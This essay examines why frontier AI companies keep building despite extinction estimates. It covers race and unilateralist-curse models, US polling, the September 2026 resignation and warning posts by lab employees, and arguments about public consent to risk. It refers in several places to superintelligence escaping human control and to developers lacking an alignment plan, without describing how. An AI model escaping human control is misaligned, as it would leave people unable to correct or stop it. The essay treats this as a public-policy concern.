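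At a risk of 10%, the founder gains about 15 years of life on average, while everyone else loses about three. Across 8.2 billion people, the expected loss is roughly 25 billion years of life. A catastrophe would also kill the founder, but they would be only one of the 8.2 billion people who died.

Money alone is unlikely to be worth 20 years of life to someone already rich. On Jones's function with γ at 2, infinite wealth would be worth only about seven months of life to a person who consumes ten times the American average and has 40 years left. Something else, such as power or a place in history, would have to account for the rest of the founder's 20 years. Greed is therefore a weaker explanation for taking a large risk of one's own death than it first appears.

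This explanation becomes stronger when rivals are also building. Suppose two companies are racing and, whichever wins, its system will have a 20% chance of killing everyone. If one drops out, its owners still face the 20% risk but lose their chance of the prize, so even a small prize is enough to keep them in the race. Tan's *The Suicide Region* analyses competition between the United States and China in a similar way.

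*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the industry's resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the danger increases. With enough competitors, companies keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would affect companies whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate" and hope to win.

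Unlike A, the hypothetical employee who believes that building makes the world safer, these companies can know that they make the race more dangerous and still join, as long as the prize outweighs the extra danger to themselves. They may also sincerely support rules that slow everyone down. According to the model, if a company convincingly commits to more caution, its competitors should slow down too. By that logic, if rivals believe that Anthropic will keep to its 14-day wait, the wait could reduce the danger by more than its direct effect on Anthropic's own research.

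### The unilateralist's curse

Companies can take too much risk even if nobody in them is selfish. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want what is best for the world, but who may each misjudge whether an action that affects everybody is a good idea. Any one member can take the action, so the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

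Suppose that building a certain AI system would be a mistake, and that five companies each have an independent 20% chance of judging the risk acceptable. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, or about 33%. At least one therefore goes ahead 67% of the time. In general, if N companies each have a probability p of going ahead:

chance that at least one proceeds = 1 − (1 − p)^N

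With ten companies, the chance is 89%. If the five companies instead voted and followed the majority, the chance would be about 6%, because at least three of them would have to make the same mistake.

The 67% figure holds only if the companies' judgements are independent. Frontier companies read much of the same research and hire from the same pool of engineers, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. If they always agreed, the chance would be 20% however many companies there were. The true figure is probably between 20% and 67%.

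Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, including voting. A company could also raise its own standard by asking whether it would still go ahead if it knew everyone else had decided against it. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that people who learn from others' inaction suffer less from the unilateralist's curse. At present, though, a frontier company mostly sees its rivals building. This might reassure it, but the rivals may think the risk is terrible and be building only because they expect others to.

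A vote among companies would also leave out people who never acquired the ability to build the technology because they had already decided it was too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that this could bias the result, and that there may be moral reasons to include everyone the decision affects.

They concede that history doesn't clearly favour their advice. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought it best not to. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to defend acting alone. But people survived most historical mistakes and could learn from them, as Australians could after a landowner released a few rabbits in 1859 and caused an agricultural disaster. No one could learn from extinction, so the past benefits of acting alone are a weak argument for letting one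 company risk it.

The curse could explain why the people who build a dangerous technology seem unusually unworried. Amodei is clearly worried, but the curse could instead apply to developers' confidence in their own companies. If several companies each estimate how much safer they are than their rivals, the ones that overestimate the difference most will be the most willing to continue.

### Evidence about developers' motives

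These models show which beliefs and preferences would be enough to make someone build AI, but little about which ones developers have. According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, Jones made his first calculations out of curiosity while watching developers and investors such as Altman wrestle with AI's promise and danger. He was working out what a society should do rather than trying to explain Altman's decisions.

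Developers' public statements only partly resemble these calculations. Aaronson didn't derive his "Faust parameter", the highest risk he would accept, from a formula. The medical benefits that Amodei expects would make G large, but he doesn't argue that they justify a 25% risk of disaster.

Häggström suspects that glory and ambition motivate Amodei more than money does, and worries that Bostrom's paper will encourage him. This is speculation based mainly on the heroic tone of one of Amodei's essays, and someone who writes grandly about saving humanity may still be building AI for the reasons they give.

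Amodei's support for an industry-wide slowdown doesn't rule out the more selfish motives. On Bostrom's assumptions, even someone who cares only about living to 1,400 should want everyone to wait for nearly three years, if they put the risk at 25% and think safety research could halve it every year.

Private records would be better evidence. They might show whether executives discussed how much danger a release would add and which benefits made it worthwhile, and if so, whether they used anything like a threshold.

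## What the public knows about the developers' views

Many developers have described their fears openly, though the public may not learn what executives say in private. Pollsters have seldom checked how many people have heard about these fears. They have often asked whether AI could be catastrophic and occasionally asked about the companies and their leaders, but they have hardly ever asked whether developers accept more risk than other people do.

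### Whether AI could be catastrophic

Most polls about extinction from AI mention AI in the question, so they can't show whether people would have thought of it themselves. The Existential Risk Observatory, which studies public awareness of such dangers, used an open question instead. It asked Americans to list, in order of probability, three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. It counted people as aware of the danger if they named AI, robots or computers, but not if they wrote only "technology".

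The share who named AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. The Observatory recruited its 300 participants through Prolific, a paid survey website. With a sample that small, chance alone could shift each result by three to five points, so the rise from 12% to 15% is weak evidence of a real change. The rise from 7% to 24% is much too large to be chance, though paid survey-takers may hear more about AI than other people do.

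The Observatory calls the method rough. Some participants contradicted themselves or didn't take every question seriously, so it doesn't consider the 24% very meaningful on its own. A critic noted that someone may know the claims about AI but think three other dangers are more likely. The Observatory accepted this but doubted that it mattered much, because very few people seriously worry about three other causes of extinction. The 24% probably measures the share of people who think of AI when extinction comes up, and more people than that will have heard of the danger.

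Polls that name AI have produced figures from 22% to 73%. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reported the lowest, from a US poll by the research firm Public First. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) described a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that Public First also polled 2,064 adults for the news organisation POLITICO on September 13–15, 2026.

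| Poll | What respondents judged | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, May 2024 | Chance that a superintelligence causes extinction within 100 years | More than 10% | 22% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | Somewhat or very likely | 53% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |
| POLITICO/Public First, September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | At least moderate | 63% |
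| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Somewhat or very concerned | 73% |

Public alarm probably didn't halve between October 2025 and June 2026 and then more than double by September. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 15% could, without contradiction, call it unlikely, describe the risk as moderate and be very concerned. If Hubinger's estimate is not far above 10%, he would belong with the 73% of voters in The Argument's poll who did not say extinction was likely.

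Even within one poll, a small change in the outcome asked about changes the result. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that, in answer to a second question in the Yahoo/YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, 63% thought AI was likely to become so advanced that people could no longer control it. So at least a tenth of the sample expected a loss of control but not the destruction of humanity. In another survey, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% of Americans were concerned that some form of technology would end the human race, as were 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry.

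Public First's 2024 question is the easiest to compare with researchers' estimates, because people answered it with a number. In that poll, 22% of the public chose a figure above 10%. In the AI Impacts survey, about twice that share of AI researchers, 41% to 51%, gave a probability of 10% or more. The researchers' question also covered permanent disempowerment, so some difference is to be expected. But Rethink Priorities had found the public more worried than researchers, with a median estimate of about 15%. If half of Americans believed the probability was about 15% or more, far more than 22% should have chosen a figure above 10% in Public First's poll.

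The two polls can't both be measuring a settled opinion. In Public First's poll, 17% also gave an asteroid strike more than a 10% chance of causing extinction within a century, far higher than astronomers' estimates. The Existential Risk Observatory found that many participants, when asked for probabilities, gave a number for AI, sometimes a high one, even if they didn't see AI as an extinction risk.

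Few people treat the danger as a priority. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues. Jain calculated that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but didn't list AI, so only about 2% thought extinction likely and listed it. However, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that only 22% of respondents in the POLITICO poll thought AI posed a very small risk to humanity's survival or none.

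### The warnings of September 2026

A person can hold any of these opinions without knowing what AI developers think. In the second week of September 2026, a series of employees described their fears on the social network X, which made it much harder for Americans who follow the news to remain unaware of developers' views.

On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his posts and many of the replies. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Coxon also said Anthropic was racing because it believed it was the only responsible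 AI company.

In a later post, Coxon said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger replied within 90 minutes that this was correct, and put the chance at over 10% in the next ten years. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to solve it.

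Other staff joined in over the next day. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said the sentiment was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone on the planet. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know what probability he would give to literal extinction, but thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current pace.

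By Wednesday night, Coxon had explained his fears on CNN, and Hinton had told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. Axios reported that Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, joined the company's board and its safety committee the same day. Christiano wrote that he expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die.

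Coxon's resignation post on X drew over 110 million views, by Axios' count. Fewer people than that read it, because a view only means that the post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several. Many of the readers lived outside the United States. Television and newspapers reached people who never use X, but nobody has measured how many Americans learned of the warnings.

The most alarming posts were also viewed the most. Within about two days, Hubinger's had 40.2 million views, about 80 times as many as Wolfe's 506,000. Hubinger's seniority and early reply must explain part of that gap, but a reader of X was still far more likely to see a developer give a frightening number than to see one decline to give any.

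People who followed the episode could therefore have thought developers were more united than they are. Zeteo collected statements from nine people who worked for, or had recently left, companies with thousands of employees, and several of the nine were safety researchers. Among AI researchers in general, only 3% name existential risk as their main worry. Coxon's phrase "the people building AI" was accurate for the colleagues who agreed with him, but it sounds as if it covers all developers.

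#### The claim that executives soften their language

Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", although he heard the same people express fear. If he is right, people who rely on interviews with company leaders will underestimate how worried those leaders are.

Coxon's account is the opposite of the accusation that executives exaggerate the danger to sell AI. He had worked at two of the companies and had given up his job, so he was well placed to know and had less reason to protect them. But he is only one witness, and nobody else can check the conversations he described. Amodei's 25% and Musk's 20% also don't sound especially softened. His account better fits other leaders such as Altman, who refused to give a number in July and sounded much more worried in September.

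Executives could also be avoiding p(doom) figures in public without meaning to hide their views. Axios points out that inside an AI company, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. An executive might avoid the number because they expect the public to hear it as a measured failure rate, but the public would still know as little about the executive's views as if they had been hidden deliberately.

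#### The political response

Politicians in Washington were divided. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence, and he invited other senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and thorough testing (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026). President Trump dismissed the warnings about existential risk. He also opposed a slowdown because China might gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

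Unlike Trump, the heads of three competing AI companies publicly supported slowing AI development. Amodei called for this within days of the resignation, and Altman and Musk endorsed the idea. Americans who heard only from politicians could get a more mixed message, since one party's senators were alarmed and the president was unconcerned.

By October, 67% of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, according to Ortutay and Sanders, though few thought either major party had an advantage on the issue. The disapproval could reflect concern about jobs or data centres as much as concern about extinction.

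### Whether people think the developers are sincere

POLITICO's poll began five days after Coxon resigned. About half of the respondents said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26% thought such statements were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important, and about a quarter chose neither.

This poll suggests that most people with an opinion take the warnings seriously. It doesn't show how many already knew about them, because the question told respondents that AI leaders were giving such warnings. Someone who had never heard of Amodei or Hubinger could still decide that they sounded sincere. The poll also can't show whether the September posts changed anyone's mind without results for the same question from an earlier month.

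None of the polls in the table measured what the public knows about AI developers' views. To do that, a pollster would have to ask respondents what they think developers believe before telling them the answer. For example, respondents could guess what share of AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, or what Amodei's estimate is.

Older surveys also don't show whether the public knows the developers' views. In July 2023, a YouGov poll asked 1,001 US voters about the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed that spring. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 70% agreed with the statement, but this doesn't show that those voters knew who had signed it.

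People can also think the warnings are sincere without trusting the people who give them. In a Quinnipiac University poll two weeks after POLITICO's, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If about half of Americans think the warnings are sincere, at least about a quarter must think so and also distrust the leaders. That combination is reasonable, since an executive's admission that a product could kill everyone is a reason not to trust the executive with it.

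The public may still misunderstand what the developers fear. Hubinger and Christiano were writing about AI that escapes human control. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. Someone who hears that AI developers think a catastrophe is possible might therefore picture terrorists using AI. Developers worry about that too, but it would call for different precautions.

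### Whether people know that the companies are going ahead

In Public First's May 2024 poll, 44% of Americans said they were not aware that many leading AI laboratories were trying to create a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Only 23% thought that trying to create one was a good idea.

The 44% figure probably understates public ignorance. The question included the fact, and some people don't like to admit they hadn't known it. Others may have had no clear idea what a superintelligence would be. In the same poll, 28% thought AI as smart as a human already existed, and only 32% were confident they could explain how modern AI models worked.

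More people must have learned of the companies' goal since then. Coxon named that goal in his first post, and only 35% of Americans had used ChatGPT several times when Public First did its survey. Asking the 2024 question again would show how much awareness has changed.

It would also help to ask whether people think the companies have solved the safety problem. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. A respondent could agree and still assume that proper safeguards exist. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence would be news to that person, and arguably more important news than his 10% figure.

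Some people understand how much freedom the companies have. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained to Ortutay and Sanders that the government was going to "allow these companies to do whatever they want". But the September warnings may have confused people as well as informed them. The leaders who gave the warnings also asked for a slowdown, and a casual reader of the headlines could have concluded that one had already started.

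#### What people would have the companies do instead

People who know that the companies are continuing may or may not object. In POLITICO's poll, 48% of respondents agreed that AI was "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue because of the benefits. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac also offered slowing down as an option, and only 30% chose to stop. Many people who choose a pause over continuing would probably accept slower development.

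| 2024 vote | See at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Would pause | Would continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris | 70% | 58% | 28% |
| Trump | 60% | 44% | 40% |
| All adults | 63% | 48% | 31% |

At least 15% of all adults saw a moderate or greater risk that AI would destroy humanity and did not choose a pause. Some may have been unsure, expected large benefits, or worried about foreign competition. Mentioning foreign competition in a poll strongly affects the answers. In 2024, Public First asked Americans to choose between keeping the United States at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly, even if that let countries like China take the lead. More chose the frontier (43%) than responsible development (35%), and the rest didn't know.

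The people who explained their answers to Public First used arguments that an AI executive would recognise. One man over 55 wrote that other countries would have no limits and would overtake the United States if it accepted any. A woman in the same age group disagreed because she thought the fear of losing a race was a poor reason to hurry. These respondents were judging a country's policy, and the 43% might not be as sympathetic to Anthropic competing with OpenAI. Still, a substantial part of the public accepts some version of the argument that slowing down would let rivals get ahead, so learning why developers continue might make people less critical of them.

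### What new information changes

Two studies give some idea of how people react when they hear more about extinction from AI. Both were done before the September warnings, and neither tested the effect of learning what developers believe.

Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a public event at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued for about 13 minutes that superintelligence would be likely to cause human extinction. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

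Participants chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The median makes the change look larger than it was, because 61% of participants gave the same answer both times. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

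| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers to the arguments changed their estimates the most, as we would expect. But the four groups had started with similar estimates, so people who already knew the arguments well were not more worried beforehand. This is puzzling if hearing the arguments reliably raises concern. Perhaps the effect of earlier talks and books had faded, or people who find the arguments weak also read about them.

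The study has no comparison group, and participants answered the second survey soon after hearing the speaker's case. Some may have felt pressure to agree with him. Participants had also chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate before it began was already 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers. An ordinary audience might change its estimates more because it would know less, or it might not listen for an hour.

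In Field's experiment, experts read a short warning and barely changed their opinions, which fits the results at the bottom of the table. Only two of the ten self-described experts at Harvard changed their answers, and both became less worried. More information may do little to close the gap between the public and people who have already made up their minds.

The other study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), tested which messages about AI would move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. Each person saw a typical message about three times.

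Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second-last among most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. The survey didn't test these explanations. It also measured each message's strength only relative to the others, so a message about extinction could be persuasive and still finish last if messages about children were more persuasive. Several of the researchers work for groups that want to mobilise the public on AI, so they had reason to look for an effective campaign slogan but no need to measure what people knew or believed.

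Less than a year later, a warning about extinction drew over 110 million views. This suggests that the source of a warning matters a great deal, since this one came from someone who had resigned from Anthropic and the survey's messages did not. It doesn't refute the study, because reading a post is much easier than contacting a senator. An experiment could test the effect of the source by showing separate groups the same estimate, attributed to a campaigner, a professor or an employee of the company, and then asking each group how likely they think extinction is.

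### Whether people know that developers accept more risk

The September warnings came closest to informing the public that developers have an unusual attitude to risk. The phrase "gambling with our lives" implies both that the technology is dangerous and that developers are too willing to accept the danger. Axios attributed to ordinary people a question that implies the same criticism: why is anyone racing towards a technology that its own builders believe could destroy us?

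Yet almost all the information in the posts was about risk estimates. How much risk Hubinger accepts depends, as with Amodei's 25%, on how high he thinks the risk would be without Anthropic. His post didn't include that number, and readers had no reason to notice that it was missing. A reader who would refuse a 1% risk of extinction and sees Hubinger's figure of over 10% will naturally conclude that he accepts at least ten times as much risk.

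In one reply that did describe a trade-off, Drake Thomas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1% higher chance that "we make it out of this situation alive", and that he expected many colleagues across the industry would too. This suggests that he values a small reduction in the risk more than a large amount of money, whereas people would expect a reckless gambler to prefer the money. He didn't say how much added risk he would accept for a cure for cancer, and the trade he described was hypothetical. Zeteo was sceptical that he and his colleagues would go through with it once Anthropic's stock market listing had made them rich.

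The most relevant poll questions cover only whether people trust developers' intentions in general. In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, summarised by Trippenbach and colleagues, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did.

People could belong to the 42% for many reasons. They might think developers care only about profit, or are honest but wrong about how dangerous AI is. They might be thinking of privacy or children who become attached to chatbots. Very few are likely to have compared the highest extinction risk they would accept with the highest a developer would accept.

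A pollster could get that comparison by asking respondents for the highest chance of extinction they would accept in return for a stated benefit, and then asking them to guess what the typical employee of a frontier AI company would say. The difference between the two answers would show whether people believe developers tolerate more risk, and how much more. Asking employees the first question would show whether the public is right.

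Until someone does, people can suspect that developers accept more risk than they would, but they can't know it.

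## Whether the public should be told and asked

Many people who suspect that developers accept more risk than the public also think developers have no right to do so on everyone else's behalf. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier AI companies impose a serious risk of catastrophe on everyone.
2. Most of the people exposed would accept less risk than the developers do.
3. Most of those people don't know this.
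4. It is wrong to impose a serious risk on people who haven't knowingly agreed to it, either themselves or through someone accountable to them.
5. So the companies must disclose the risk and how much of it they accept, and someone accountable to the public must set the limit.

The premises about exposure, tolerance and knowledge are factual, so evidence could refute them. No survey could settle the premise about agreement, because it is moral. Whether a risk is "serious" is also partly a moral judgement, but people who disagree about the odds could still agree that this risk is serious, because even a 0.1% chance of killing everyone means about 8.2 million expected deaths.

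It is easier to show that the industry imposes a risk than that any one company does. A, the hypothetical employee who thinks stopping would be more dangerous than continuing, would deny that their company adds any risk, but could agree that the companies together do.

People who make this argument may think the gamble is bad. They may also think a few executives had no authority to take it, however good it is. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases could still hold the second view.

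### Advocates of public control

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, puts the responsibility on governments. In February 2026 he said governments were letting private companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" and called this "a total dereliction of duty" (Fortune, 2026). According to Courthouse News, he thinks it is up to world leaders to act together, which makes sense if companies are in a prisoner's dilemma.

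Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers kills about 17% of the time, which is within the 10% to 20% range that Hinton and Musk have given for the risk from AI, but the comparison leaves out AI's benefits. Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery better accounts for them. It also strengthens the case for consent, because a surgeon who thinks an operation has a 20% chance of killing the patient has to say so and get permission first.

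Senator Bernie Sanders is more concerned with who decides. In a September 2026 statement, he objected to leaving the future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" and said that people throughout the world "must determine that future".

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, wants the public to know about developers' values as well as their tolerance for risk. He argues that a significant minority of AI researchers don't fear human extinction because they would welcome a world of digital minds in our place. Ordinary people want their children and culture to survive, so he expects a moral backlash against AI if they find out.

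If Miller is right, asking developers for the highest chance of extinction they would accept isn't enough, because some of them don't count extinction as a loss. Page's reported remarks and Sutton's question show that some prominent people hold such views, but nobody has counted how many developers share them. Telling the public that these views are typical could therefore mislead it. A company could ask its own leaders to state publicly whether they would regard the replacement of humanity as a catastrophe.

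### Why everyone's consent is too much to ask

If imposing any risk without consent were wrong, nearly all technology would be forbidden. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to the risk, and aircraft occasionally crash into houses. Getting everyone's permission would be practically impossible for anything that affects the whole world, since even if only one person in a million refused, about 8,200 people could each block it.

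The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick faced this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He believed that people have strong rights against being harmed, and asked how small a chance of harm would still violate those rights. If the answer is "any chance at all", people are hardly free to do anything. But Nozick couldn't see a principled way for a theory of rights to set a higher threshold.

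One alternative Nozick considered was to allow risky acts as long as the person responsible compensates anyone who gets hurt. That works reasonably well for car accidents, but after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Nozick also noticed that compensating victims does nothing for people who were afraid but escaped injury. People who fear for human survival because of AI could already complain that such a scheme gives them nothing for their fear.

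Nozick thought that people who forbid a risky activity sometimes owe compensation to the person they stop. He thought they owed it to someone with epilepsy who loses the right to drive, because driving is an ordinary and important part of life, but not to someone who wanted to play Russian roulette on an unwilling person. Developers would presumably say that their work is much more useful than Russian roulette, though Russell would say it is just as dangerous.

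The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more practical standard in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He starts from the premise that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, but allows exceptions because social life would otherwise be impossible. On his view, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, two people may endanger each other by driving because the permission is mutual and both get to travel.

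| Standard | Driving | Building superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone exposed agrees | Fails | Fails |
| Victims receive compensation | Mostly passes, through insurance | Fails if the harm is extinction |
| The risk belongs to a fair system that benefits each person exposed | Probably passes | Depends on the risk and on who gets the benefits |
| An accountable government knowingly allows the risk | Passes | Depends on whether a government has really decided |

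Hansson's standard requires the system to benefit each person, which is harder to achieve with AI than benefiting people on average. Four of the five people in the earlier threshold calculations would gain from a superintelligence with a 10% chance of killing everyone, but the fifth, who expects only one extra year of life, would lose. Developers could improve that person's position by making the technology safer or sharing its benefits more widely.

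The system must also be fair. Drivers expose each other to similar dangers, but most people can't do the same to an AI executive, and they will have little say over how the executive uses a superintelligence if it works.

### Objections to asking the public

Elected governments already accept risks for their citizens, so perhaps nobody needs to ask the public again. President Trump opposes a slowdown, and in September he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). One could argue that American voters have agreed to the race for superintelligence through their president.

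A government's decision is probably the most realistic form of consent, and it would satisfy the premise about agreement if the government understood the risk and voters could hold it to account. But Americans elected Trump almost two years before the warnings of September 2026, and they were voting on many other issues. Congress has done little to restrain the industry (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*), but its inaction doesn't mean it has decided that the risk is acceptable. The US government also can't agree to a risk of extinction on behalf of the about 96% of people who live in other countries, which is a good reason to want an international agreement.

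Delaying AI could also mean losing people it would have saved. If AI could prevent all of the 170,000 deaths that happen each day, waiting a year would mean about 62 million deaths, or 0.76% of humanity. If we count every life equally and ignore future generations, the delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a reduction of 0.08 points would be enough.

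These numbers matter for where the limit should be, but they don't show that AI companies should set it. People with fatal illnesses are part of the public and could argue for a higher limit than everyone else wants. But if a majority voted to wait, some patients who never agreed to the delay would die because of it. Neither building nor waiting can have everyone's consent, so the best people can hope for is a fair way of deciding between them.

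Some people worry that a frightened public would decide badly. Poll answers change a great deal with the wording, and the aviation standard that most Australians say they want might rule out technology they would be glad to have. Experts are also better placed to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

Estimating a risk is different from deciding how much of it to accept. An engineer may know much more than a bus driver about whether an AI system will obey its developers, but has no special knowledge of how much danger the bus driver's children should face for a given benefit. In medicine, doctors estimate the risks of a treatment and patients decide whether to accept them. In Kennedy's study of rectal cancer, patients would accept more risk than physicians would, so leaving the decision to physicians would have denied many patients a choice they wanted. If asked about AI, the public could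 likewise set a higher limit on risk than developers expect.

A citizens' assembly would be a better way to ask the public than a quick poll. Randomly chosen people would hear from experts for several days before voting, which would give them time to understand the numbers and question the developers. The organisers would need to include experts who disagree, since whoever chooses the speakers can influence the result.

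#### People who already think the danger is high

Even if most Americans are already worried about AI, they could still learn from disclosure. They may not know that Hubinger thinks Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, or that the companies haven't said how much risk they would accept. People can also know about a danger without agreeing to it, as when those who live near a polluting factory know exactly what comes out of its chimney but have no way to stop it.

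Disclosure could also reassure people. If most developers resemble B, who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, the public may currently greatly overestimate how worried developers are. Anyone who supports informed consent has to allow for the possibility that learning this might make people more willing to let the companies continue.

To judge the risk, people would need to know how likely the company thinks a catastrophe is if it builds the system and if it doesn't, how much added risk it would accept, and what benefits it expects. It would also help to know how much the staff disagree, because a company-wide estimate of 5% means something different if a quarter of its researchers would say 40%.

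### If developers are no bolder than other people

The premise that developers tolerate more catastrophic risk than the public is the least well supported. Half of the Australians surveyed refused a 1% risk of catastrophe, but nobody has asked developers the same question. Critics whose whole case is that developers are reckless could therefore turn out to be wrong.

Most of the argument for telling and asking the public holds even if developers accept no more risk than the public does. A surgeon has to ask for a patient's consent even when both would choose the same operation. Similarly, if it is wrong to impose a serious risk on people without their agreement, it is wrong even when the decision-maker is as cautious as they are. If developers do accept more risk, the wrong is worse, because the people exposed would probably have refused.

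Similar averages would also hide large differences between individuals. Suppose the typical developer and the typical Australian would both accept a 1% risk. If companies went up to that limit, about half of Australians could still be exposed to more risk than they would accept. The claim that many people would accept less risk is therefore much easier to defend than the claim that developers are unusually bold, and it is enough to give those people grounds for complaint.

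Whether other criticisms hold up depends on why developers build. If they are like A, each company may honestly believe it is making the world safer, and blaming it for imposing a risk seems unfair. The blame then shifts to governments for not stopping the race, as Russell argues. If developers are like B, the main dispute is about the size of the danger, so the public needs independent estimates more than a new limit. Only developers like C could be described as reckless gamblers.

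The founders' conflict of interest would remain in all three cases, and we don't usually let people with so much to gain decide what counts as safe for everyone else.

### Who sets the limit in other industries

In September, Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said that voluntary commitments based on companies' own risk tolerance are "not how this works in any other industry", Roll Call reported.

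Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a study for the Centre for Future Generations, compares AI with nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. In those four industries, government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk by weighing a technology's benefits against its potential harm. Companies must then show that their products are safe enough, and government or independent inspectors check them at the start and again later. AI companies mostly govern themselves, without continuous outside oversight.

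These agencies rarely ask the public to vote on a risk limit. The aviation limit, for example, came largely from the industry's own accident record. But unlike AI developers, the agencies don't profit from the product and they answer to elected governments, so voters have someone to blame if the limit is wrong.

Experts on AI agree that companies shouldn't decide alone. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, published at Oxford, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 379 specialists in AI and AI policy to rate 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), and 166 took part.

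| Who should set the thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

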